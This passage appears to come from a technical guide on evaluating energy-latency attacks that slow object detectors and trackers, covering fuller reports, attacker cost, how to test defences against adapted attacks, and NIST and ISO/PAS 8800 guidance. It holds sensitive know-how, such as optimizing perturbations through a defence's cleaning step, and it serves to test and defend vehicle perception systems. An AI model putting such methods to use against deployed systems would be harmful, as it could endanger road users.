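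The frames ran one at a time, so the table doesn't show the backlog that late frames could cause behind a live camera. It also doesn't show that a vehicle would crash. The example illustrates how to read a report rather than how detectors typically fail, because no published perturbation has yet produced this exact combination of unchanged mAP and missed deadlines.

### What a fuller report adds

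| Addition | Mistake that its absence permits |
|---|---|
| Energy per frame | Missing an attack that drains the battery without delaying the boxes |
| Active and lost tracks over time | Stopping the test before the tracker's pool has filled |
| Streaming AP | Treating every late box as useless, or every correct box as current |
| Recovery time | Assuming that the harm ends when the attack does |
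| Closed-loop result, with the fallback stated | Assuming that a delay causes a crash, or that a safe stop is harmless |

The product determines which additions are worth the effort. The energy figure matters more for a battery-powered camera than for a car. If the deployed system has a tracker, the tracker's time and pool size belong in the minimum report, because an attack may leave the detector's own timings unchanged. Closed-loop tests take the most work and are the hardest to generalize, so they make most sense after easier measurements have shown a delay that could matter.

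The fuller report should also count truncated and missing outputs, since a timing table alone can make them look like good performance.

### What the attack costs the attacker

Most papers report how much an attack slows the victim but not how much effort the attack takes. Gu and colleagues think that reporting both, under a stated threat model, is the most useful practice the field lacks. They separate the one-time effort of developing an attack from the effort of each attempt to deliver it, and they count failed attempts.

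Suppose preparation costs *P*, each attempt costs *d*, and an attempt succeeds with probability *p*. An attacker then needs 1/*p* attempts per success on average, so for *n* successful attacks

average cost per success = *P*/*n* + *d*/*p*

Suppose preparation costs $600, each attempt costs $20 and one attempt in four succeeds. A single success then costs $680, but if the attacker succeeds 100 times, each success costs $86. A universal perturbation can spread its preparation cost in this way because nearly all the computation happens in advance. But if it works on only one model version, as the EVADE study found for the attacks it tested, the attacker has to pay much of the preparation cost *P* again for every new target.

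An attacker who tailors a perturbation to each frame has to compute it during the attack rather than in advance. For YOLO models, *TrackFlood* uses 40 optimization steps per frame, each of which requires running the detector and computing gradients back to the pixels. At 30 frames per second, the attacker would have about 0.8 ms for each step. The report should therefore state how long a perturbation takes to compute and on what hardware. If the attacker can't keep up with the camera, the result is still useful as a stress test but doesn't describe a live attack.

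An evaluation should also report what access the attack requires. *TrackFlood* assumes that the attacker can alter pixels between the camera and the detector, for example through a compromised camera driver. Someone with that access could probably hold back the frames instead. A perturbation might be harder to notice, but the evaluator should explain why an attacker would choose it over simpler sabotage.

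Gu and colleagues count as the victim's cost only what the attack adds to the normal cost of running the system. Dividing the victim's cost by the attacker's makes sense only if both are in the same unit, such as dollars. They also warn against dismissing an expensive attack on a safety-critical system, since someone who wants to make a particular vehicle brake late may be willing to spend a lot.

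### How to test a defence

Testing a defence takes at least four runs, because both clean and attacked frames must be run with the defence off and on. The defence must have the same settings in both of its runs. Otherwise an evaluator could report the timing from a strict setting and the clean accuracy from a lenient one. Gu and colleagues report that TrackShield, the defence for trackers, lowered tracking accuracy (MOTA) on clean video by 0.97 points with a conservative alarm threshold and by 42.49 points, from 57.19 to 14.70, with the most aggressive one.

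The clean frames should include crowded scenes, where a cap discards real objects. TrackShield sets its caps at the 99th percentile of the counts on clean video, so about 1% of clean counts exceed a given cap. Those counts could all come from the same busy junction, and the lost objects would barely change an average taken over mostly empty roads.

*TrackFlood* shows that a defense can discard many detections for little gain in speed. It tested a cap on the number of detections that enter the tracker, using RT-DETR on fairly dense scenes with about 23 detections per clean frame. A cap of 10 reduced the slowdown of the whole pipeline from 1.08-fold to 1.01-fold but admitted only 42% of the clean detections. A cap of 40 admitted 97% but left the slowdown at 1.07-fold. The attack caused no missed deadlines even without a cap, so the cap of 10 discarded more than half of the clean detections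 without preventing any late frames. A cap might help more against a stronger attack, but that would need to be tested separately.

*TrackFlood* acknowledges that the share of detections a cap admits only roughly measures the harm the cap does. That share doesn't show whether the admitted boxes are correct, or whether the discarded ones contained pedestrians or parked cars. An evaluator should measure accuracy on the admitted boxes and report it separately for the classes that matter most to safety.

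An evaluation should report results for attacks adapted to the defence. The evaluator should assume that the attacker knows the defence, and should recompute the perturbation with the defence in place. If the defence cleans the image first, the attacker can optimize through the cleaning step. If that step has no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation, and if it is random, the attacker can average over many random versions of it. Such adaptations defeated the image transformations in the cloud-server case that Gu and colleagues describe.

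If a defence relies on a cap, an adapted attack would use confident phantoms to push out the real objects, and an evaluator who measured only time would count the defence as a success. If several stages have caps, the attacker can also stay just below each one and let the delays add up. Gu and colleagues found no defence that had been shown to limit an attack's effect across a whole pipeline, so the evaluator should always report end-to-end time.

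Frames that a defence drops count as missed deadlines, as in any other test. If the defence returns a shortened list of boxes instead, the evaluator should score that list as it is, so that every discarded object counts as a missed detection.

Two cases from outside object detection show how large these losses can be. Gu and colleagues describe tests of AESOP, an attack on systems that chain several models together. The defences either let throughput collapse or discarded 96.7% of the data. A defence for a shared cloud service cut the 99th percentile of latency for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 ms. But it also made the service reject 52.1% of legitimate but unauthenticated requests, up from 2.8%, which a table of latencies alone would not have shown.

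### What official guidance asks for

Official documents cover the threat, and some of their general requirements would support a timing test. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives energy-latency attacks their own identifier, NISTAML.014, which an evaluator can use to label the threat. The document defines common terms, classifies attacks and discusses defences to inform later standards and practice guides. NIST also warns that many defences rest on experiments rather than proofs and may fail against new techniques, which is a good reason to test them against adapted attacks.

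The main document on AI safety for road vehicles is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization. According to its introduction, AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on products or processes, so the document concentrates on how a manufacturer builds an argument that a particular system is safe. A manufacturer that wants a limit on running time under attack would therefore probably have to choose and justify that limit itself.

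Such a limit is easy to leave out. The worked example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which applies parts of the specification to a YOLO detector for traffic signs, does not include one. Yet the requirements that Hawkins lists from the specification would fit a timing test well. Developers must assess how differences between the development computer and the target device could affect safety, test components both alone and in the integrated system, and give every component test a pass or fail criterion.

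The example's safety requirements for the detector don't limit its running time, though. Hawkins starts from the need to recognize a stop sign soon enough to stop, and derives a requirement to detect the sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A detector tested on recorded video could meet this requirement even if every result arrived a second late, and in that second a car at 50 km/h would travel 14 of the 80 metres.

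Hawkins then combines the requirements for missed, false and misplaced signs into a single requirement of at least 0.90 mAP for stop signs. To meet the robustness requirement, a detector must reach the same score in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and with damaged or partly hidden signs. Hawkins says developers must justify why this threshold satisfies the original requirements, but that justification could fail under attack. AP stayed at 0.90 in the earlier example with 10,000 low-ranked phantoms, so a detector that reported thousands of false stop signs would still pass.
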